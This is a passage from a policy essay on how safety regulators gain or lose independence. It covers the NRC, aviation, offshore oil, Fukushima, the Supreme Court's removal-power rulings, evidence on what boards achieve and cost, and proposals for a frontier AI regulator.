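Some of the promotional role has recently returned. The NRC rewrote its mission statement after Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. In a speech printed in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (2026), Senator Shelley Moore Capito praised the new version for recognizing "that we need to preserve and rapidly expand nuclear capacity". She also called licensing the reason the agency exists.

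POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a plan to put licensing and inspection staff in the same units. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, linked the plan to the national priority of deploying nuclear technology faster. The merger may improve safety, because inspectors and license reviewers learn from each other. But a manager in charge of both has a deadline only for issuing licenses, which may take priority over finding faults.

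The NRC is also narrowing the advisory committee's work. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November 2026 rule the NRC will no longer have to send license renewals to the committee, which may shrink from nine members to seven. The committee's chairman supports the rule.

### Airlines, oil rigs and Fukushima

The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to encourage civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and Congress removed the promotional duty that October. The legislators wrote in their report that they did not expect the FAA to change how it worked and mainly wanted to reassure the public. The FAA still trusted Boeing too much when it approved the 737 MAX two decades later, so the dual mandate cannot be the only reason a regulator trusts a manufacturer too much.

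The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from them, and inspected their rigs. When a rig stopped for safety work, the government lost income. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. The department split the agency into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue collection.

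Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 meters above the sea. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-meter estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

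A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and the company. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, made a similar point to Nilsen, citing "self-inspections" that had overlooked safety problems. In 2012 Japan set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

### Why accident investigators left the regulator

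An agency that only regulates still has its own record to defend. In May 1935, an airliner low on fuel crashed in fog in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department's aviation bureau made the safety rules, ran the radio beacons that guided pilots, and investigated crashes. It blamed the airline, which in turn blamed a faulty government beacon. A Senate committee put much of the blame on the bureau.

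Congress created an independent investigating board in 1938, but two years later President Roosevelt moved its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. When the FAA took over the rules in 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board kept the job of investigating crashes. In 1967 that job went to a new National Transportation Safety Board, which at first depended for money and support on the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent. Congress ended that dependence in a 1974 law, reasoning that nobody could investigate properly while attached to an agency whose decisions might have contributed to the crash.

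The safety board can compel witnesses to testify, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, and the Transportation Department must answer within 90 days. This leaves it free to criticize the FAA, but the FAA can reject its recommendations. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the board recommended fire detectors for holds of that type. The FAA decided they would cost too much. It required them in 1998, after the ValuJet fire, which began in the same type of hold.

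### Theories of capture

The steamboat pilots' association captured part of a regulator by controlling who could get a license. The political scientist Marver Bernstein offered a more general theory of capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, a scandal makes the public angry enough to demand a commission. The commission starts out vigorous, but voters lose interest while the companies keep sending lawyers and engineers. With few other allies, it gradually comes to avoid conflict with the industry. Bernstein thought independence from the president made this worse, because it left commissions without the one politician strong enough to support them.

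The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation from the start and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $1 each and gives five companies $2 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford a lobbyist. Licensing is especially useful to existing companies because it can keep out new competitors. Industry capture of a regulator may therefore produce rules too strict for newcomers, as well as rules too lax for everyone.

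Stigler's theory does not easily explain cases where the industry lost. Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978, although most big airlines wanted to keep it. The theory also fits control of prices and competition better than safety regulation, because one company's accident can hurt the whole industry.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that writers too often use "capture" for any decision that pleases an industry. They say a critic must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about that shift. They also define capture as a consistent or repeated pattern.

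The NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse run until February 2002 meets much of this standard, though it was only one decision about one plant. An earlier inspection would have been safer, the delay saved the owner money, and the owner sent the NRC misleading information. The 2026 cuts to inspections are a weaker case so far. They save the industry money, but the public may lose little if plants are as safe as the commissioners believe.

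### Fees, expertise and jobs

The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The companies cannot refuse to pay or switch to another regulator, so these fees are less dangerous than the ones steamboat inspectors competed for under the 1838 Act. But they give companies a reason to press Congress for a cheaper regulator. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* quotes Nieh telling a hearing that changes under the ADVANCE Act had saved about $6 million and 30 full-time posts in licensing, and about $9 million and 40 posts in oversight. Companies want fast licensing, but they have less reason to object to losing inspectors.

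Fees can also lead a regulator to work faster. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews, and the agency negotiates its target dates with the industry. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or be withdrawn from the market later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but the pattern held in a corrected analysis. That analysis can't prove that rushed reviews caused the problems.

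A regulator can also come to depend on a company, without any bribe or bad motive, because it knows too little to disagree. The NRC's loss of experienced staff increases this danger. At the May 2026 hearing, EIN Presswire reports, Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency was meeting its deadlines while reviewing roughly one application at a time, and that meeting them would be harder when several new reactor types arrived together. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that better methods, as well as harder work, were making reviews faster.

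Regulators can't avoid hiring from industry, because many of the best engineers work there. The greater worry is that officials will go easy on a company that might employ them later. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general found that an offshore inspector had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. But a reputation for toughness can make an official more employable. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers found that those who later joined law firms defending companies had generally enforced the law more aggressively. Federal law sensibly bars former officials from ever representing a company in a specific dispute they handled in government, but it doesn't stop an inspector from hoping for a job.

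### Fixed terms and *Humphrey's Executor*

Congress tried to protect commissions from presidents mainly by limiting when a president could appoint or remove members. The NRC has five commissioners with five-year terms, one ending each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A new president can choose the chair immediately but normally won't have appointed a majority until the third year in office. The law also allows a president to remove commissioners only for cause, and a disagreement over policy does not qualify. If a president can dismiss members at will, those who want to keep their jobs can guess what is expected of them, so the president may never need to dismiss anyone.

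The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914, had the same protection. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies, without giving a legal cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

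Humphrey was a poor example of neutral expertise. In his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey owed the job partly to party loyalty and perhaps to close ties with lumber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation. For-cause protection covered such a commissioner as fully as it would have covered an impartial expert.

### The White House and the NRC in 2025

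President Trump used executive orders to take more control of the NRC before the Court changed the law. The February 2025 order that sent the NRC's significant rules to the White House for review also made the president's reading of the law binding on the staff of independent agencies. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules in coordination with White House officials and his cost-cutting team. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) notes that industry executives stood beside him as he signed. The NRC had rejected a reactor design from one of their companies because the application lacked information about possible accidents.

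On June 13, 2025, President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029. Trump had appointed him in 2020, and President Biden had reappointed him. The email firing him gave no reason. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction." Hanson said that Trump had fired him without cause.

Nobody has shown that the firing changed a particular safety decision. Crowell and Matthew Marzano later opposed some of the inspection cuts in writing, and Crowell criticized the loss of staff in front of senators. But in September 2025 Crowell had told the Senate that the president could fire him any day. A commissioner who knows this needs more courage to vote against a reactor the president wants.

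### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's words giving "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so those who help must answer to the president, and they do so only if the president can remove them. He found support in a decision by the first Congress in 1789 and a 1926 ruling about a postmaster. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the majority counted all of these as executive power. Roberts added that an agency cut off from the president is still subject to politics and tends to become more obedient to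 Congress, and that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a general power to remove officials. For about 140 years, Congress and presidents of both parties had created commissions with some independence, relying for most of that time on the Court's approval. Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters but argued that stability and impartiality do too. Presidents already influenced commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. Without protection from removal, a president can defeat a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, as had just happened at the FTC. Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

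Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. Congress could delegate that power by a simple majority, but a president can veto a bill to take it back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover it. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit such delegations. For a safety regulator, such limits could be worse than presidential control, because Congress would have to settle more technical details itself, as it tried to do for steamboats in 1838.

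Some also defend the decision on practical grounds. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) calls its policy consequences mixed but welcomes its support for presidential review of independent agencies' rules. Such a review can catch costs that a specialized agency has overlooked.

*Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes a Harvard lawyer who cautions that the ruling does not expressly end federal energy commissioners' protection from being fired. Nor does it expressly end that protection for members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But the NRC makes rules, judges cases and orders plants to close, so its commissioners would probably lose if they sued over a firing.

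The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it upheld for-cause protection for the bank's governors and held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to two early national banks that presidents did not fully control.

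The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) finds this history unconvincing and compares the Federal Reserve to the old railroad commission instead. Even if the majority is right, a safety board would struggle to use the exception, because the steamboat board dates only from 1852 and its members had no protection from removal.

### Insulation a new board could still have

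The FDA and the FAA show that a regulator can work without for-cause protection for its head, but they also show some of the risk. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge reversed the secretary's decision, finding it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The FDA's scientists had put their reasons on the record, so the judge could compare them with the secretary's.

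The table combines options from the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) with inferences from the opinions.

| Protection | Available to a new board? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection for members | Almost certainly not, if they license, make rules or enforce them | – |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes | The president can end a term early |
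| Senate approval of members | Yes | Seats may stay empty |
| Minimum attendance or more than a bare majority for decisions | Probably | Firings can stop the board from acting |
| Public evidence, written reasons and court review | Yes | Courts act late and defer on technical facts |
| Job protection for hearing judges | Unsettled | The Court left open only the status of certain specialized courts |
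| Job protection for inspectors and engineers | Unsettled | The government can reclassify some posts as policy jobs |
| For-cause protection for a body that only investigates and advises | Possibly | It cannot order anyone to act |

Voting rules could protect safety even when the president fires board members. Suppose a board has five seats, the president's party may hold at most three, and granting a license takes four votes. If the president fires both members of the other party, the remaining three cannot grant a license. Under approval regulation, a plant awaiting a license then stays closed at least until the Senate confirms a fourth member.

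The same rule would be dangerous for enforcement, because a president could protect an operating plant by firing enough members to prevent a vote. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members. Congress could therefore require four votes to grant a license or weaken a rule, but only a simple majority to suspend a license in an emergency. If the board had too few members to vote, senior staff could order the emergency suspension. The president could still pressure the staff, and a small minority could block good reactors along with bad ones.

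Separate investigators may have the best claim to lasting protection from dismissal by the president. The majority in *Slaughter* said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished investigating and informing from the power to enforce the law. The National Transportation Safety Board is close to this model, but it may not qualify because it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licenses. Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025.

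## What the boards achieved and what they cost

A board's independence is worth protecting only if the board makes its industry safer, and that is hard to show. The best test would be to put a random half of an industry's companies under a board and compare their accidents with those of the other half. No legislature has tried this, so researchers mostly compare accidents before and after a law, but several things can distort that comparison.

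Legislatures tend to create a board after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Engineers keep improving their machines, so accidents may already have been falling for decades. A new board may also count accidents differently from whoever counted them before. When accidents are rare, luck can hide a real improvement. If a board cuts serious accidents from an average of four per decade to two, there is still about a 27% chance that its first decade will be no better than the decade before.

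Luck is especially hard to rule out with nuclear power, because Three Mile Island is the only American power plant accident that melted much of a reactor's core. There are also no unlicensed power reactors to compare with the licensed ones. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines whether closer scrutiny in licensing made American plants safer once they were running, but says that its data and methods cannot credibly establish cause.

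### The steamboat board's own figures

Steamboats exploded often enough that a change in the rate could be measured. In its first annual report, in November 1853, the steamboat board said that explosions were happening at one-fifth of their earlier rate, and that deaths had fallen by 75% and property losses by more than 90%. Mashaw reports that the board was confident the law had helped, but left "each one to judge for himself" how much of the improvement was luck.

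That was wise, because figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled imply that boiler explosions killed 10 people on the western rivers in 1853 and 114 the next year.

By 1857 the board had five years of results. It put deaths in the five years before the law at 1,571, and deaths on the western rivers in the five years after it at 315. But the first number came from newspapers and the second from inspectors, and in the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did. Halving the earlier number leaves about 790, so deaths fell by perhaps 60% instead of 80%. Traffic on the western rivers grew by almost half between the two periods, so the risk to each traveler fell by more than the number of deaths did.

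The board also reported that insurers preferred inspected steamers and that owners of exempt boats were asking for inspections. If so, people with money at stake valued the inspections.

### Thirty-six years of boiler explosions

Langlois and his coauthors tried to separate the law's effect from the long-term improvement. One of them, David Denault, had used directories of lost steamboats to correct the newspaper and government lists of explosions. The team divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the estimated miles that passengers and crew traveled. The table groups their annual figures around the laws of 1838 and 1852.

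| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2 | 42 |

The explosion rate fell by more than half after the 1838 law, but it had been falling since the 1820s. Once that trend was taken into account, the law had no detectable effect.

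The 1852 law cut the explosion rate by an estimated 65% and the death rate by an estimated 83%, after accounting for changes over time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. Projecting the earlier trends forward gives about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 without the law, compared with the 47 that happened. The actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected one in 1853, but more than half of it in 1860, so the law seems to have brought forward some improvements that would eventually have come anyway.

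Anything else that changed around 1852 could have produced the same pattern. The most likely candidate is the doctor pump, which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was stopped. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with it, so the water could run low at the dock, where most explosions happened. Doctor pumps spread in the years just before 1852. The estimated effects are weaker with 1854 or 1856 as the starting date, which fits an effect of the law somewhat better than a gradual change in equipment. The two explanations overlap, because the law required an adequate water supply.

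The paper credits the pressure tests more than any other provision of the law, though it suggests that federal research probably mattered more in the end. Its model leaves out fires and collisions, which the board also worked on.

The difference between the two laws is the most useful result for anyone designing a regulator. Both required regular boiler inspections, but only the second provided for salaried inspectors, a pressure test, and a board that could take away an engineer's license.

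### French standards and British insurers

France and Britain offer a rough comparison for factory boilers. Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that France had only about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s, so it could set standards before the technology spread. An 1828 formula fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall: *t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3, where *t* is in millimeters, *d* is the boiler's diameter in centimeters, and *n* is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one meter across working at five atmospheres needed a wall at least 10.2 millimeters thick. State mining engineers inspected each boiler once a year, but only from the outside.

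Britain already had thousands of boilers and left factory owners to look after them. From 1859, insurance companies covered boilers against explosion and inspected each one five times a year, including once from the inside. One company charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and 3 for the insurance.

In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, but only about 2 in 10,000 of the British boilers that insurers inspected. The insurers controlled the risk better because they looked for corrosion and told owners what to repair, while French engineers mostly checked that a boiler had the required safety devices. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would explain part of the difference.

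Even in the 1880s, insurers covered only about half of British boilers. Fressoz gives these annual rates for 1882 to 1892:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |

If insured British boilers still exploded at a rate of 2 in 10,000, the uninsured half must have exploded at a rate of about 8 in 10,000. The French figure isn't a fair test of the 1828 standards, because France had dropped the thickness rule and the annual official inspection in 1865, after pressure from industry. By then its system increasingly resembled Britain's.

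The American figure shows how little insurance does where few owners buy it. A boiler insurer opened in Hartford in 1867 but, according to Fressoz, attracted too few customers to reduce the risk as British insurers had. Many American boilers also ran in remote sawmills with poor machinery. Insurers had found the better way to inspect boilers, but only a law could require every owner to accept such inspections.

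The inspectors' own interests affected what they reported. After an explosion, French mining engineers tended to blame the workers, since a badly worn boiler would have reflected poorly on their inspections. British insurers wanted the law to hold owners responsible, because that gave owners a reason to buy insurance.

French standards did not obviously make boilers more expensive. French makers complained in 1860 that British rivals could produce boilers 30% to 40% more cheaply, but they blamed the price of coal and metal, and the larger size of British workshops. The rule on wall thickness may have encouraged a safer design, the water-tube boiler, because narrow tubes did not need thick walls.

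### What regulation added to the price of a reactor

In American nuclear power the costs were much larger. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Costs per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They rose even among plants with the same standard reactor design, which engineers had expected to get cheaper to build with practice.

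The paper then splits the cost of one common type of plant into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in that cost. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites this figure in arguing that growing regulation made plants burdensome to build. But indirect costs don't necessarily come from regulation, since a badly run site also needs more supervisors.

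Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the materials and labor in the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety checks that interfered with work on the site, and about another 30% to design changes, some of them meant to improve safety. The rest came from falling productivity that regulators had not directly caused. In a survey at six plants, for example, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27% of their unproductive time.

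The 30% figure is therefore probably too low for regulation's total effect on the cost of this building. It is also weak evidence about whole plants, because these materials and labor made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost and assigning causes required judgment.

The timing of new requirements may have mattered more than their number. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a rise in the number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many changes applied to plants already under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. Among reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later completed, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework rather than financing. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, since the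 plants still unfinished in 1979 probably included many that were already in trouble. Some of the changes also fixed dangers the accident had exposed.

Other countries have controlled reactor costs better. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the American Enterprise Institute's version of the same analysis, reports that South Korea's costs fell by about 40% from its first reactor to its most recent, and that China's fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt at an early plant to about $1,300 at the latest ones. Both countries license reactors, so licensing does not have to drive costs up. But they differ from the United States in more than regulation. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, which blames regulation for American costs, points out that France, South Korea and China standardized their plants because central authorities owned and ran the industry. Eash-Gates and colleagues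 also warn that independently checked cost data from China and South Korea are scarce.

None of these studies puts a value on the accidents that regulation prevented. They also leave out the harm from air pollution when a utility burned coal because a reactor cost too much.

### Faster drugs, more withdrawals

Drug regulation is easier to study because the FDA has approved hundreds of drugs under changing rules. The economist Sam Peltzman compared new drugs before and after the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. In 1973 he reported that the number reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more from drugs that never reached the market than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. But new drugs also became scarcer, to a lesser extent, in Britain, which had no such law at the time. So the law probably caused only part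 of the American decline.

After the FDA began charging for reviews and working to deadlines, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Economists estimated in 2008 that the earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most about 56,000 years of life, even assuming that faster reviews caused every withdrawal.

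The estimate of harm was weak because it relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to send to the FDA, which put deaths from the painkiller Vioxx at 1,349. An estimate based on the medical records of patients in California implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths nationwide, or at least 627,000 years of life lost. On those numbers, the harm from Vioxx alone exceeds all the estimated benefit, so whether the benefit exceeded the harm depends heavily on one drug. However, an FDA official called the higher death toll a product of assumptions, and nobody has shown that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

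*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data from a longer period to follow up Carpenter's earlier finding about drugs approved just before a deadline. Most of the urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth. The paper also tracked 337 drugs after approval. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high as for the others. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 12% of the deadline drugs were. The odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were 3.3 times as high.

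Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is imprecise. The results could also reflect the drugs themselves, since difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more trouble anyway. The study also compared these drugs with ones approved at similar points in the review before the deadlines existed, and that comparison supported the original results. This makes the alternative explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out. The study didn't measure what patients gained from getting drugs sooner, so the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

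### Who can afford to apply

The cost of approval is mostly fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. If approval costs $20 million, it adds $2 to the cost of each unit for a company that sells 10 million units and $20 for one that sells a million.

The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found evidence of this in a 1990 comparison of American and British drug companies. American regulation greatly reduced innovation at the smallest firms, while the largest gained more from weaker competition than they lost in research. Small companies now discover many new drugs, and often avoid part of the barrier by selling a drug to a large company, or partnering with one, before the most expensive trials. Approval can also help a newcomer, since doctors will prescribe an unknown company's drug if the FDA has examined it. In nuclear power, the new company TerraPower got a construction permit, but it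 had very wealthy backers.

Established companies may welcome such barriers. Steamboat owners supported the licensing of engineers in 1852, and Langlois and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Licensing might shift some training costs to the government and the engineers, and it would stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified people. The second effect would also make passengers safer.

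Frazier's AI policy brief, *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, uses steamboats to argue for letting a technology spread before regulating its proven harms. The cost of shipping 100 pounds upstream from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5.00 in 1815 to $0.25 in 1860. Frazier credits years of experiment in a market that the Supreme Court had opened by striking down a steamboat monopoly. But New York had granted that monopoly to one group of investors, and it had nothing to do with safety. The trade also kept growing after the 1852 law, with passenger-miles on the western rivers rising by 37% between 1852 and 1860. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people on those rivers before that law, from 1825 to 1852, and Frazier accepts that better measurement and earlier corrections could have saved lives.

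### Where the evidence is strong

The case for a board is strongest when accidents are common and inspectors can find the cause in advance, as they could with a weak boiler. When disasters are rare, there are too few for statistics to show whether a board prevents them, so the case depends on particular faults that regulators caught or missed. Boards may still prevent rare disasters, but anyone who promises a measurable improvement within a few years is probably overconfident.

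The evidence on costs is more useful for deciding how to regulate than whether to regulate. A board can avoid some of the expense by settling its requirements before a company builds, and some of the danger by letting reviewers miss a deadline when they find a new problem. It could also waive fees for small applicants, although they would still have to pay for the tests.

A legislature could make the next board easier to judge by starting to collect accident and usage records before the law takes effect, then introducing the requirements at different times in different places. Congress unintentionally came close to the second step in 1852, when it applied most of the steamboat law to the western rivers two months before the rest of the country, but the gap was too short to learn anything from.

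## Proposals for an AI regulator, sorted by who holds each power

As of December 2026, no country has a combined-powers board for frontier AI, although Americans have been proposing one, or parts of one, since 2023. Several early proposals would have required companies to get a license before training or releasing a powerful model. Most newer ones let companies go ahead but allow officials or a judge to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

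### From licenses to California's board

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the industry, wanted AI systems to go through a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

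That September Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks, report harmful incidents and allow the body to audit it. The senators did not specify how the body would write rules or judge cases.

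In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued more fully for oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They reasoned that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that copies can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and described requiring a license to release a model, or perhaps to train it, as one way to enforce the standards. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed a full system of approval regulation for the largest projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before release, similar to the NRC's construction permit and operating license.

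In 2024, California's legislature passed a milder bill, S.B. 1047, covering models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve a state agency's rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. The board could not have licensed, inspected or punished anyone, and the attorney general would have enforced the law in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make developers publish safety plans but don't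 require a license.

### What governments already do

No American law requires the government's approval for a new model. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

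On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models until July 1. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model. According to Claims Journal, both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems its officials had found.

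*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, calls this licensing in practice. That fairly describes the effect, since a company now has good reason to get officials' agreement before a release. But a licensing board normally publishes what an applicant must show and gives a refused applicant a hearing. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors regulation, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria.

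In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of regulation later.

The European Union has gone further by statute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require changes. The Commission can also restrict a model, order its withdrawal, and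 fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. So the Commission inspects and judges, and can add some detail to the legislature's rules. The AI Office has a dual mandate to promote European AI and supervise it.

In China, a company must generally file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. Legally, this is a filing, but in practice the company waits until officials have accepted it. Provincial officials review the company's safety tests before the national agency does. These tests mostly concern the service's output, including whether it refuses politically forbidden questions. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would miss some of the dangers that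 American proposals address.

### Six American proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

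Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. ARI published its blueprint in August. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework, which MeriTalk summarizes. On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

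The table compares these six proposals with two earlier ones and with existing practice.

| Proposal or regime | Who licenses or blocks models | Who inspects | Who judges | Who makes rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Independent body licenses developers | The same body | Not settled | Not settled |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No license; a court could order a halt | Private auditors | Courts | State agency, with the board's approval |
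| United States now | Commerce Department, through export controls | Federal testers, if the company agrees | No dedicated process | No published standard for release |
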